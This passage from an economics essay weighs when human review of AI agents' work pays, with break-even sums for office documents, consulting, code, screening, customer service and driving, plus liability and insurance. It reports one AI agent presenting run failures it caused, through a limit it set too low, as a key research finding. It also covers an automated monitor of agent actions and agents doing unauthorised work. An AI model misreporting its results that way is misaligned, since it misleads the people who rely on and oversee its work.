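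Planting errors has limits. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, it mainly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones, so planting only false citations might not help reviewers catch wrong sums. An earlier version of the method increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

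Even if planting errors didn't sharpen reviewers' attention, it would let a firm measure their catch rate, which it can't do from ordinary records. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 56% and 81%. The firm has to remove the planted errors they miss before the work goes out. It should also be careful about using the scores to judge employees, because Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of surveillance and that people may learn to game it.

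Reviewers also need enough time, and a reason to use it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, though rarity had a stronger effect. Mitchell and colleagues advise firms to drop targets for how much work gets approved, and not to assign review to anyone who benefits from approval. Passi and Singh add that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They warn that a reviewer without real control becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs blame rather than preventing harm.

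A firm need not give all its reviewers equal authority. It can test them on a mix of work with planted errors and work it knows to be correct, to find out which of them resemble the best tenth of the judges. It could give those reviewers the final say on matters of judgement, and let the others block an output only when they can show that something in it is wrong.

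## On which tasks does review pay in measured practice?

To apply the formula, a firm needs an error rate, a review cost and a loss for each kind of work, but few firms publish any of these. The best measurements are for office documents, where researchers have timed both the work and the review.

### Office documents

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test made up of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with work that includes spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks and their own finished versions. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared unlabeled versions from an AI and the professional.

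The researchers then asked how long a job would take if an expert tried the AI first, reviewed the result, and did the whole job by hand whenever the result fell short. If q is the share of AI documents that fall short,

average time = AI's time + review time + q × time to do the job by hand

Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a job by hand and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than the expert, but graders preferred its work to the professional's only 39% of the time. If the expert reviews the AI's version and redoes the job by hand the other 61% of the time, the average is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working without AI. An expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough finishes 1.39 times faster.

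| Model | Preferred to the professional's work | Speed-up without review | With review, one attempt | With review, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

An expert who used GPT-4o and reviewed its work would have been slower than one who used no AI. Trying the AI first saves time only if the chance of a good document exceeds the review time divided by the time to do the job by hand. That ratio is 109/404, or about 27%, and including GPT-5's running time raises it to 28%. To save money, the chance must exceed 24%, because a review cost $86 and doing the job by hand cost $361.

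Several of these assumptions understate the benefit of using AI. The graders were new to each task, whereas an expert who had commissioned the document would already know the brief and could probably review it faster. The calculation also assumes that nobody checks the professional's own work. If a colleague spent 109 minutes checking that too, the job would take 513 minutes without AI. With GPT-5 it would take 426, including time to check anything redone by hand, and the speed-up would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

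*Counting the Bandages* puts GPT-5's true speed-up between 1.1 and about 3.6. The low figure applies under the harshest assumption, that every failed document must be redone from scratch. If each needed only a trivial fix, the job would take 113.5 minutes, which gives the high figure. Both are far below the "roughly 100x faster" in OpenAI's announcement, which counted only the model's own time.

The calculation makes the AI look too good in one respect, because it assumes that the expert catches every failure. Suppose the expert caught only 54% of them, as participants did in the small study of people checking an agent's answers. Fewer documents would be redone, so the speed-up would rise to 1.6 and a firm that measured only speed would prefer this reviewer, even though 28% of the documents sent out would fall short.

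### What the review of a document buys

The speed-ups for reviewed AI work are measured against a person working alone. A firm deciding whether to keep the reviewer needs to compare reviewed with unreviewed AI work, which requires knowing how bad the failures are.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to grade the GPT-5 documents that had lost to a human professional's. The experts preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of the ratings and judged it usable but weaker in about half. They judged it unfit for use in about 29%, including about 3% where they judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation of fraud.

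If 61% of documents lost and 3% of those were catastrophic, then 1.8% of all documents were catastrophic. A perfect reviewer would pay for themselves on catastrophes alone if each one cost about $4,700 more than repairing it, which is the $86 review divided by 1.8%. With a catch rate of 54%, the threshold rises to about $8,700. Of the researchers' examples, a wrong diagnosis could easily cost that much, but an insulted customer might not. The 61% may include some ties, in which case catastrophes were rarer and the thresholds are higher.

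The break-even loss per document is considerably lower when every unfit document is counted. These made up about 18% of GPT-5's output, so review pays if leaving the average one uncorrected costs at least about $490 more than repairing it. If experts had redone only the unfit documents and accepted those that were merely weaker, the job would have taken about 185 minutes, a speed-up of 2.2.

Better instructions helped as much as a good deal of review would have. When the researchers told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting, the share of its slide decks with glaring format errors fell from 86% to 64%, and graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Under the one-attempt formula, that 5-point gain saves 20 minutes of an expert's time per job, at almost no extra cost.

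### The same sums with a newer model

In the most recent comparable result, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 84.9% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 on 80.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 67.3%. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, did so on 47.6%. Counting ties as successes makes sense here because a tie is good enough to send.

The table below shows the same calculations for GPT-5.5. They assume that the model takes as long as GPT-5, that a review still takes 109 minutes and costs $86, and that failures are as serious as before. Nobody has published newer figures for any of these.

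| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that fall short | 61% | 15% |
| Speed-up with review, one attempt | 1.12 | 2.3 |
| Speed-up with review, repeated attempts | 1.39 | 3.0 |
| Review's share of the total time, one attempt | 30% | 62% |
| Extra loss per unfit document at which review pays | $490 | $2,000 |
| Extra loss per catastrophe at which review pays, counting only catastrophes | $4,700 | $19,000 |

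A better model makes the reviewed workflow much more attractive than working by hand, but it also weakens the case for review. Review now takes most of the remaining time. Halving review time would raise the speed-up from 2.3 to 3.4, nearly as much as eliminating every failure would. A firm that loses $1,000 on each unfit document would have gained from reviewing GPT-5's work but would lose money reviewing GPT-5.5's.

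Later models have probably moved the thresholds further, but OpenAI has stopped reporting the number that would show this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead gives scores on a variant called GDPval-AA v2, which uses Elo ratings to rank models by their results against each other. GPT-5.6 Sol rates about 250 points above GPT-5.5. By the usual Elo formula, it should win roughly four in five comparisons with the older model, but that does not measure how often a professional would accept its work. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omit GDPval.

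The GDPval tasks are also easier to get right than much office work. Experts rated 89% of them well specified, and everything the AI needed was in the brief. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models did best on jobs that take a person less than two hours. A firm that hands over long jobs with vague briefs should expect an error rate above 15% and more value from review.

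### Freelance projects and research work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5, with better software around the model, later reached 15.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 probably does better, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

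Suppose a client can judge a finished project in a tenth of the time a freelancer would need to make it. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying an agent first and hiring a freelancer if it fails would have been slower than hiring a freelancer from the start (0.93 times the speed). At 15.8% it is slightly faster (1.06 times), and at 40% it would be about 1.4 times as fast.

All of those gains depend on someone checking the result. Because 84% of Claude Fable 5's projects were below standard, review pays whenever the cost of delivering a bad project exceeds the cost of repairing it by at least 1.2 times the price of the check. That is almost certainly the case for an architect's drawings or a company's advertisement.

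GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval's tasks but succeeded on only 6.3% of these projects. It scored 31.3% on OpenAI's internal set of management consulting tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.2%. Because the same model's results vary this much between sets of tasks, a firm has to measure an agent's error rate on its own work.

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tested agents on its own staff's tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the agents by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and every output would have needed revision or rejection. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A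 reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed that finding. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test with newer models, and again none of the six met the standard.

For work like this, the firm can't drop review, so it has to decide whether the draft is worth having at all. Based on GDPval's times, even a draft that always needs correcting saves time if the expert, after reviewing it, can correct it in less than about 290 minutes, or 72% of the time the expert would need to do the job by hand.

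Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test and now partly automates it.

### Consulting

An early experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied people who were the only reviewers of the AI they were using. The researchers gave consultants GPT-4, now several generations old, and a business problem they had chosen because the model handled it badly. *Counting the Bandages* calculates the cost of the errors.

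| | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 60.0% | 26.2 min |

The consultants with the overview saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 percentage points more wrong answers, which works out to 47 minutes saved per additional wrong answer. The figure for the group with GPT-4 alone was 49 minutes. Using the AI on this problem was therefore worthwhile only if a firm could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time.

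A second reviewer would have had little time to help. Redoing the extra wrong answers from scratch would take an average of 9.2 minutes per task (24.5% of 37.7 minutes), which leaves just over two minutes to identify them. On tasks that suited GPT-4, by contrast, consultants were 25% faster and their work scored at least 30% higher. The consultants would have gained most from knowing in advance whether a task suited GPT-4.

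Current agents do far better on this sort of work but still fail often. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports results on tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take a professional several hours. The top score, by Claude Sonnet 5.5, is 75.5%, with a margin of about 5 points. Mercor earns its money from this kind of work for AI developers, so it has some interest in tests that remain hard. If the error rate is a quarter, a reviewer who costs $86 and catches 54% of the failures pays for themselves when a failure costs about $650 more than repairing it. The refund on a single consulting report can be many times that amount.

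### Software

Human review may be less useful for code, because developers can undo most mistakes and tests find many of them first. The randomised evidence is mostly about speed. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Their estimates of the effect were wrong by about 40 percentage points, so a firm should be wary of relying on its staff to judge whether AI saves them time.

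*Counting the Bandages* reanalysed METR's data. Measured by total hours, the slowdown was 24%, because the times with AI were more spread out. After a colleague's review, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing work done with AI and 9.7 minutes fixing work done without it. The gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, reviewers found more to send back when AI had helped.

In METR's late-2025 follow-up, by contrast, returning developers were 18% faster with AI, or 25% faster by total hours. Only nine developers returned, and METR warns that the follow-up's tasks and participants were not a fair sample. Both studies used tools that are now out of date, and neither compares reviewed with unreviewed code.

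Company records come closer to that comparison. At the software firm that doubled its output per developer, the share of changes with substantive human review fell by 27 percentage points, yet reverts and later fixes stayed flat. If reviewers had been catching serious errors in one in twenty of those changes that nothing else would have caught, the share of changes that the firm later reverted or fixed should have risen by more than a percentage point. The firm therefore seems to have lost little by dropping those reviews.

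One reason open-source maintainers gave for rejecting agents' patches was code that worked but was badly written. Such code makes later changes slower and more expensive. Revert rates don't measure this effect, so they understate the value of review in a project that people will maintain for years.

Some software work, such as moving a live database, is much harder to undo. A migration can lose or corrupt customer records, and a firm may not notice until its backups are out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% on the company's internal database migration tasks, up from 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A failed test task doesn't necessarily mean a corrupted database, but at that failure rate a person should approve the plan before the agent runs it.

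### Agents that operate a computer

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra also include a rare measurement of an agent with and without a check on its actions. The company ran its agents on computer tasks chosen to provoke unwanted behaviour, once unaided and once with Auto-Review, an automated safeguard that can reject an action.

| | Without Auto-Review | With Auto-Review | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
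| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% | 25% |

The check removed 17.7 errors per 100 tasks from the older agent and 0.6 from the newer one, about 30 times fewer after a single upgrade. The error rate fell ninefold, and the remaining errors were harder to catch. The earlier evidence on rare errors concerned people, but software that screens an agent's actions seems to have a similar problem.

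A human reviewer would now face an error rate of 1.8%, and presumably a much lower one on ordinary tasks. If each approval takes $2 of a reviewer's time and reviewers catch half of the errors, review pays for itself only when an error costs more than about $220 beyond the cost of fixing it. Review would therefore often be worthwhile for bank transfers, but rarely for filling in a form or updating a contact's phone number.

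### Court filings

Legal citations are the clearest case in which a check costs much less than the error it can prevent. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. If looking up a citation takes two minutes, checking a brief with 20 of them takes 40 minutes, which costs $200 at $300 an hour. Against a $5,000 fine alone, the check breaks even if one brief in 25 contains an invented case. This calculation excludes the damage to the client and to the lawyers' reputation.

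Checking whether a case appears in the legal database is easy to automate because the answer is yes or no. The lawyer's time is better spent deciding whether a real case supports the argument, which takes longer and requires judgement.

### Screening for breast cancer

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could take over part of that work. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which AI scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-scoring scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Both could see the AI's findings.

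The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, or roughly 900 fewer per 1,000 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group and 5.0 in the other, and the false alarm rate was only slightly higher with AI, at 1.5% compared with 1.4%. Cancers found between screenings, some of which the screening had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76).

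Once the AI was in use, the second radiologist was a pure cost for most scans. The trial can't show whether the first radiologist was too, because a person still read every scan. Missing a cancer is so harmful that the first radiologist could be worth keeping even if the AI's error rate were very low.

For other medical work, *Counting the Bandages* cites a trial in which physicians with AI help spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored 6.5% higher on clinical reasoning than physicians working alone. This supports giving doctors AI, but it doesn't measure what the doctor adds to the AI.

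### Customer service

An AI support agent's reply costs little to check, and its mistakes usually cost little too. If an employee paid $30 an hour takes a minute to read a reply, the review costs 50 cents. When the worst result of a mistake is a second message that costs the firm $5, review breaks even at an error rate of 10%, assuming the employee catches every error. When the agent can wrongly promise a $600 refund, review breaks even at one such error in 1,200 replies. A sensible firm would let the agent answer questions without review and require approval for refunds.

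Customers also do some of the reviewing. A customer who gets a useless answer can see that at once and ask for a person, but one who gets a plausible wrong answer may act on it.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced much of its human customer service with an AI assistant. In February 2024 it reported that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and 25% fewer came back with the same problem. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. The early figures covered only speed and repeat contacts, so they may have missed customers who gave up.

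The benefit of keeping a person in every conversation varies with that person's skill. *Counting the Bandages* also summarises a study of support staff who could use or ignore an AI's suggestions. Less skilled employees resolved 30% more problems per hour, and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled gained little or no speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

### Driving

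A safety driver in a robotaxi is a reviewer who watches the agent continuously. At $25 an hour and an average of 12.5 miles an hour in city traffic, the driver costs $2 a mile. If the car would otherwise cause one injury crash per million miles, a driver who prevented all of them would cost $2 million per crash prevented. Some crashes cost more than that, but most injuries are minor, and a bored driver would not prevent every crash.

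Robotaxi companies have mostly replaced the safety driver with remote staff who respond to help requests from the cars. In 2023 Cruise, then owned by General Motors, said that its cars needed help every four to five miles, and that remote staff were assisting a car for 2% to 4% of its time on the road. At 3%, one person could in principle serve about 33 cars, but in practice would have to serve fewer to keep cars from waiting.

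Remote operators can help a driverless car stuck behind a delivery van, because the car can stop safely and wait for an answer, but they cannot prevent a crash that happens in two seconds. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise stopped its driverless service soon afterwards.

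Removing the safety driver has worked well where the car drives well enough on its own. According to a study by Waymo, its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on comparable roads, over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The study compared the cars with human drivers, so it does not show how many of the remaining crashes a safety driver would have prevented.

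### Where each task falls

The table combines these measurements with rough judgements. The error rates are not comparable across rows because they come from tests with different definitions of failure. The last column reflects the interests of everyone affected, not only the firm's.

| Task | How often the agent falls short | Cost of a check | Loss from an escaped error | Can the firm undo it? | Does human review pay? |
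|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents with full instructions | 15%; perhaps 4% unfit for use | $86 | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Until somebody relies on it | If an unfit document costs about $2,000 more than its repair |
| Freelance design and media projects | 84% for Claude Fable 5 | Small beside the project's price | A rejected project | Usually, by redoing the work | Yes |
| Open-ended research | Nearly always needs revision | High | A false conclusion | Until publication | Yes, if the draft is worth using at all |
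| Banking, consulting and legal analysis | About 25% | An hour or more of an expert's time | A refund or a lost client | Rarely | Yes |
| Code changes in a well-tested project | Serious errors seem rare | A developer's time and the wait | Usually small | Usually | For risky changes and code that must last |
| Database migrations | About 36% in one company's test | Small beside the loss | Lost or corrupted records | Only with good backups | Yes, before the agent starts |
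| Computer tasks behind an automated check | Under 2%, on tasks chosen to provoke errors | About $2 | From nothing to a lost payment | Depends on the action | Only for actions that are costly and hard to undo |
| Citations in court filings | Varies with the tool | About $200 per brief | $5,000 or more | No | Yes, though software can do the lookup |
| Mammograms | Low, but not measured without a reader | One radiologist's reading | A cancer found late | No | Second reader only for high-risk scans; first reader untested |
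| Customer service replies | Varies by firm | About 50 cents | A few dollars, sometimes hundreds | Usually | Only for refunds and other commitments |
| City driving by a proven system | Fewer serious crashes than human drivers | $2 a mile for a safety driver | Injury or death | No | Remote help, yes; a safety driver, probably not |

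## Who bears the loss from an error that review would have caught?

Reviewing a report in the worked example is worth about $41, but that figure adds together what the firm, its client and everyone else would save. The firm alone pays for the reviewer, the delay and the repairs. If it bears only a share λ of the loss from an escaped error, review is worth less to it:

N for the firm = q·s·(λL − k) − (1 − q)·f·w − r − d

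If the firm bears 30% of the loss (λ = 0.3), an escaped error costs it $600 instead of $2,000, and it loses about $8 on each review. The firm breaks even on review when λ is about 0.42.

| | Value of review to everyone | Value to the firm at λ = 0.3 | λ at which the firm breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | +$41 | −$8 | 0.42 |
| Reviewer catches 35% of errors, not 70% | +$7 | −$17 | 0.79 |
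| 1% error rate and a $20,000 loss | +$113 | +$15 | 0.19 |

If review is only slightly worthwhile overall, a firm that bears three quarters of the loss from errors will stop reviewing. If errors are very expensive, a firm may keep its reviewer even when it bears only a fifth of the loss.

At λ = 0.3, the break-even error rate is 7.4% for the firm and 2.0% for society as a whole. If an agent's error rate lies between the two, review is a source of reliability for society but a pure cost for the firm.

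A firm can also keep its reviewer but check less carefully. In Lijo's search model, a firm that bears 30% of the loss would spend about 6 minutes instead of 12 checking an output from an agent with a 10% error rate. Errors would escape review in 2.9% of outputs instead of 0.85%, although an outsider would still see a reviewer at work.

The client could solve the problem by paying extra for review. If the firm bears 30% of the loss (λ = 0.3) and the client bears the rest, review saves the client $49 per report and costs the firm a net $8, so both gain if the client pays $20 more for a reviewed report. This works only if the client can tell whether someone read the report. It also fails when the people who would suffer have no contract with the firm, such as welfare claimants affected by a faulty report to a government department.

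### What sets the firm's share

A firm's share of the loss depends first on the law. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. A chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the website gave the correct rule, that they could not. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal member rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02.

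Sookman (2024) describes the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. California has since gone further with a statute that, since January 2026, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

When an error overcharges customers and most of them don't complain, the firm can profit from it even if it is liable to those who do. Moffatt paid C$650.88 more than the bereavement fare would have cost, and the airline had that money until it lost the case. If every customer who received the same bad advice could win the same award, the airline would still profit unless more than 80% of them made a claim. This leaves out staff time and bad publicity, which may have cost Air Canada far more than the award. But Moffatt spent 15 months getting the money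 back, and few people would do that for C$650.

Who bears the loss also depends on the standard of care. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligence, and under that rule a firm that takes reasonable care may owe nothing for the errors that still get through. Suppose the firm in the worked example would owe the full $2,000 for an error in an unreviewed report but nothing for one in a reviewed report. Review is then worth about $71 to the firm, a net $41 from the losses it prevents plus $30 from avoiding liability for the errors its reviewer misses.

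Under product liability, the injured person does not have to prove negligence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It mainly targets the company that makes the software, not the firm that uses it. It covers individuals' injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a client's losses from a bad report. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so national law and contracts still decide who pays for most business losses.

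Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees, which leaves most of a large loss with the firm that deployed the agent. The firm may then cap what it owes its own clients. If a consulting firm limits its liability to $600 per report, λ in the worked example falls to 0.3, and review then costs the firm more than it saves. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but it didn't give the tribunal a copy, so the case doesn't settle whether such terms would have protected it.

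If the AI provider promises to cover the firm's losses, the firm has less reason to review the agent's work, but the provider has more reason to build an agent that makes fewer errors.

Reputation can raise λ, but only when somebody finds the error and traces it to the firm. Deloitte's false references became public because an outside researcher noticed them. Once an error is public, the firm may lose more than the error cost society, because some of what it loses, such as a client who moves to a competitor, is another firm's gain. λ can then exceed 1, and a firm may buy review that is not worth its cost to society. At λ = 2, for example, the firm would gain about $1 per report by reviewing an agent with a 1% error rate, even though the review costs society $13 more per report than it saves.

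Bankruptcy lowers λ for the worst errors. In the earlier case, 999 of every 1,000 escaped errors cost $500 and the other one costs $1.5 million. A firm with $200,000 in assets can lose no more than that, however much a court awards. Its average loss per escaped error is about $700 instead of $2,000, so λ is 0.35 and the firm loses about $5 on each report it reviews. It would need about $340,000 in assets for review to pay for itself. Tougher liability law would not change this, because the firm already owes more than it can pay when the worst error occurs.

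### Insurance and AI exclusions

Insurance can pay the victims of a firm that would otherwise go bankrupt, but it may also weaken the firm's reason to review. Suppose the firm is liable for every escaped error and its policy pays everything above the first $500. Review then costs the firm a net amount of about $12 per report and saves the insurer $52.50. A premium discount between those amounts for firms that review would leave both better off. The insurer would need evidence that the reviewers catch errors, such as how many planted errors they find.

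In 2026 insurers have mostly tried to avoid AI risk instead of pricing it. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for them. According to the law firm Fenwick, the general liability exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. A consulting client's financial loss would normally fall under a professional liability policy, so this exclusion may matter little to the partner with the report.

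Some insurers have gone much further. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes wording that removes cover for any claim "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". Under that clause, an insurer might reject a claim over a report even if AI wrote only the summary and the summary was accurate. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that Berkley, another insurer, has introduced an exclusion it calls "absolute", but that cyber or property policies may still cover some losses, such as those from a failed logistics platform.

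Insurance Journal (2026) quotes a forecast that some version of these exclusions will spread rapidly to most kinds of cover, but how widely they will apply may not be clear until firms renew their policies.

An exclusion makes review more valuable to a firm that can pay its own losses. In the example with the $500 limit, that value would rise from −$12 to +$41. For a firm that can't pay, the exclusion mostly moves the loss to the victims. Fenwick compares the trend to cyber risk, which insurers first covered by default, then excluded, and later sold as separate cover. If AI follows the same path, insurers could make human review a condition of separate AI cover.

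### A reviewer who takes the blame

The opposite problem arises when a reviewer reduces the firm's liability without catching errors. Suppose the firm in the worked example bears 50% of the loss from an error in an unreviewed report, but only 30% if a person has signed it. Courts, clients or the press may accept the signature as evidence of care, or blame the person who signed. The firm can pay for a proper review or pay $5 for a signature from someone who hasn't read the report.

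| | Average cost to the firm per report | Average cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $50 | $100 |
| Proper review | $38 | $59 |
| Signature only | $35 | $105 |

A signature without a proper reading is the best option for the firm but the worst for everyone together. Counting the people who review an agent's work would therefore be a misleading way to judge its reliability. If such a signature did not reduce the firm's liability, it would cost the firm $55, and a proper review would be the firm's best option.

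Nobody seems to have measured how often firms keep reviewers in order to have someone to blame for errors. In many legal systems an employer must pay for its employees' negligence, so blaming the reviewer does not by itself free the firm from paying. Any benefit to the firm from blaming the reviewer must come from appearing to have taken reasonable care or from protecting its reputation.

Catalini and colleagues expect accountability to remain one of people's jobs. They describe a "named party responsible" for an agent's results, who contributes a professional licence or has something to lose. This could improve review, since a person whose licence is at risk has a strong reason to read carefully. But a reviewer without enough time to read and the authority to refuse becomes the "moral crumple zone" that Passi and Singh warn about. Even with that authority, a reviewer who is blamed for missing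 errors but not for rejecting good work will tend to reject too much.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini and colleagues base their prediction that companies will deploy unverified systems on a model that compares two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

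Computing power does not appear in this formula, so verification gets cheaper only if experts become more experienced or less expensive, or if outcomes become known sooner. A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person, and it can afford to verify the agent's work when verification costs less than a set budget. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on which of these two conditions they meet.

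| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Cheaper to leave to people | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top but stay in the same column. Code that a compiler can check in milliseconds moves into the safe zone, while choosing start-ups to invest in, where the result may take ten years to appear, moves into the risky one.

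The formula includes the whole wait in the cost of verification because the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. This makes long-term work unaffordable to verify almost by definition. In practice, a partner can check the sources and arithmetic of a ten-year strategy in an afternoon, which would catch many errors before anyone knows whether the strategy will succeed.

A firm that releases unchecked work saves money immediately and bears only part of the harm. Catalini and colleagues show that firms will check less than would be best for everyone if λ, the share of the social cost they bear, is below 1 and each extra unit of checking costs more than the last. The mathematics is sound, but the result follows almost directly from assuming that λ is below 1, and the paper doesn't estimate λ for any industry.

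Catalini and colleagues also claim that verification budgets fall to the minimum as liability approaches zero. Their profit equation does not imply this. It counts only verified work as output, so a firm with no liability would still verify some work to have something to sell. The result appears only in a simplified version that leaves out revenue. For the claim to hold, clients have to pay as much for unchecked work as for checked work. The paper describes such a market in words, with buyers who can't tell the two apart. That is plausible for a report with invented references, but less so for software that crashes on the first day.

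The model also exaggerates the case for review by giving unverified work no productive value, even though 95% of unreviewed reports in the worked example contain no error that matters. It similarly assumes, without measurement, that using AI to check AI greatly worsens the drift away from what people want, although the AI judges discussed earlier shared only some of their mistakes.

### Who trains the next reviewers?

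Catalini and colleagues' other concern is that automation removes the work through which people learn to review. They call this the Missing Junior Loop. In the core model, experience grows with routine work and deliberate practice and fades at a constant rate, so in the long run

experience = (time in routine work + time in practice) / rate at which experience fades

Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and lose a tenth of their experience each year. Their experience settles at the equivalent of five years. If agents take over half the routine work, their experience falls to three years, and verifying a task costs two-thirds more at the same wage. To stay at five years, people would have to triple the time they spend on practice.

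This calculation follows from the model, but Catalini and colleagues assume its two most important inputs. They take it as given that people do less routine work as agents improve, and they set practice time from outside the model. The model doesn't include firms' choice of how many juniors to train, so the paper asserts that firms will train too few without deriving it.

A good argument supports the assertion, however. A junior's useful work used to cover part of the cost of training, and once an agent does that work for less, the firm has to pay the full cost. Training that costs $60,000 and makes a reviewer $100,000 more productive over a career is worth buying. But if there is an even chance that the reviewer soon leaves for another firm, the first firm can expect at most $50,000 of the benefit. Juniors could accept lower pay in return for training, but many could not afford to.

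The evidence so far is indirect. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaces work rather than assists people. This fits the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that firms have worse reviewers now or will later.

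One of the paper's extensions implies the opposite, that a loss of experience would make verification cheaper. It assumes that experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so a more experienced reviewer works faster but costs more per check. Letting wages rise as experts become scarce could remove the contradiction, but the core model holds wages fixed.

Experts' corrections can also serve as training data for later agents. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse, because experts help automate their own jobs. Training on these corrections would also lower the agents' error rate, so a firm with fewer good reviewers might need less review.

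### Can firms buy too much checking?

Pinter shows that firms can spend too much on verification even when each chooses sensibly. In this model, verification means measures such as hidden tests that discourage agents from unauthorised work, not a person reading their output.

If one software firm introduces hidden tests, its agent does more useful work, and the firm hires more engineers to work alongside it at the going wage. If every firm does the same, they compete for a fixed number of engineers and wages rise. This makes useful AI work less profitable, which pushes the agents partly back towards unauthorised work. Because each owner's improvement partly disappears when the others introduce the tests too, a small cut in verification by all of them together would save more than it lost. The higher wages are not themselves the problem, because people in the model receive both wages and profits.

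That result assumes that agents' unauthorised work creates no shared risk. If that work can also damage systems that many firms rely on, more verification protects everyone. Each firm is too small to noticeably change the overall risk, so it ignores this benefit, much as if its λ for the shared loss were zero.

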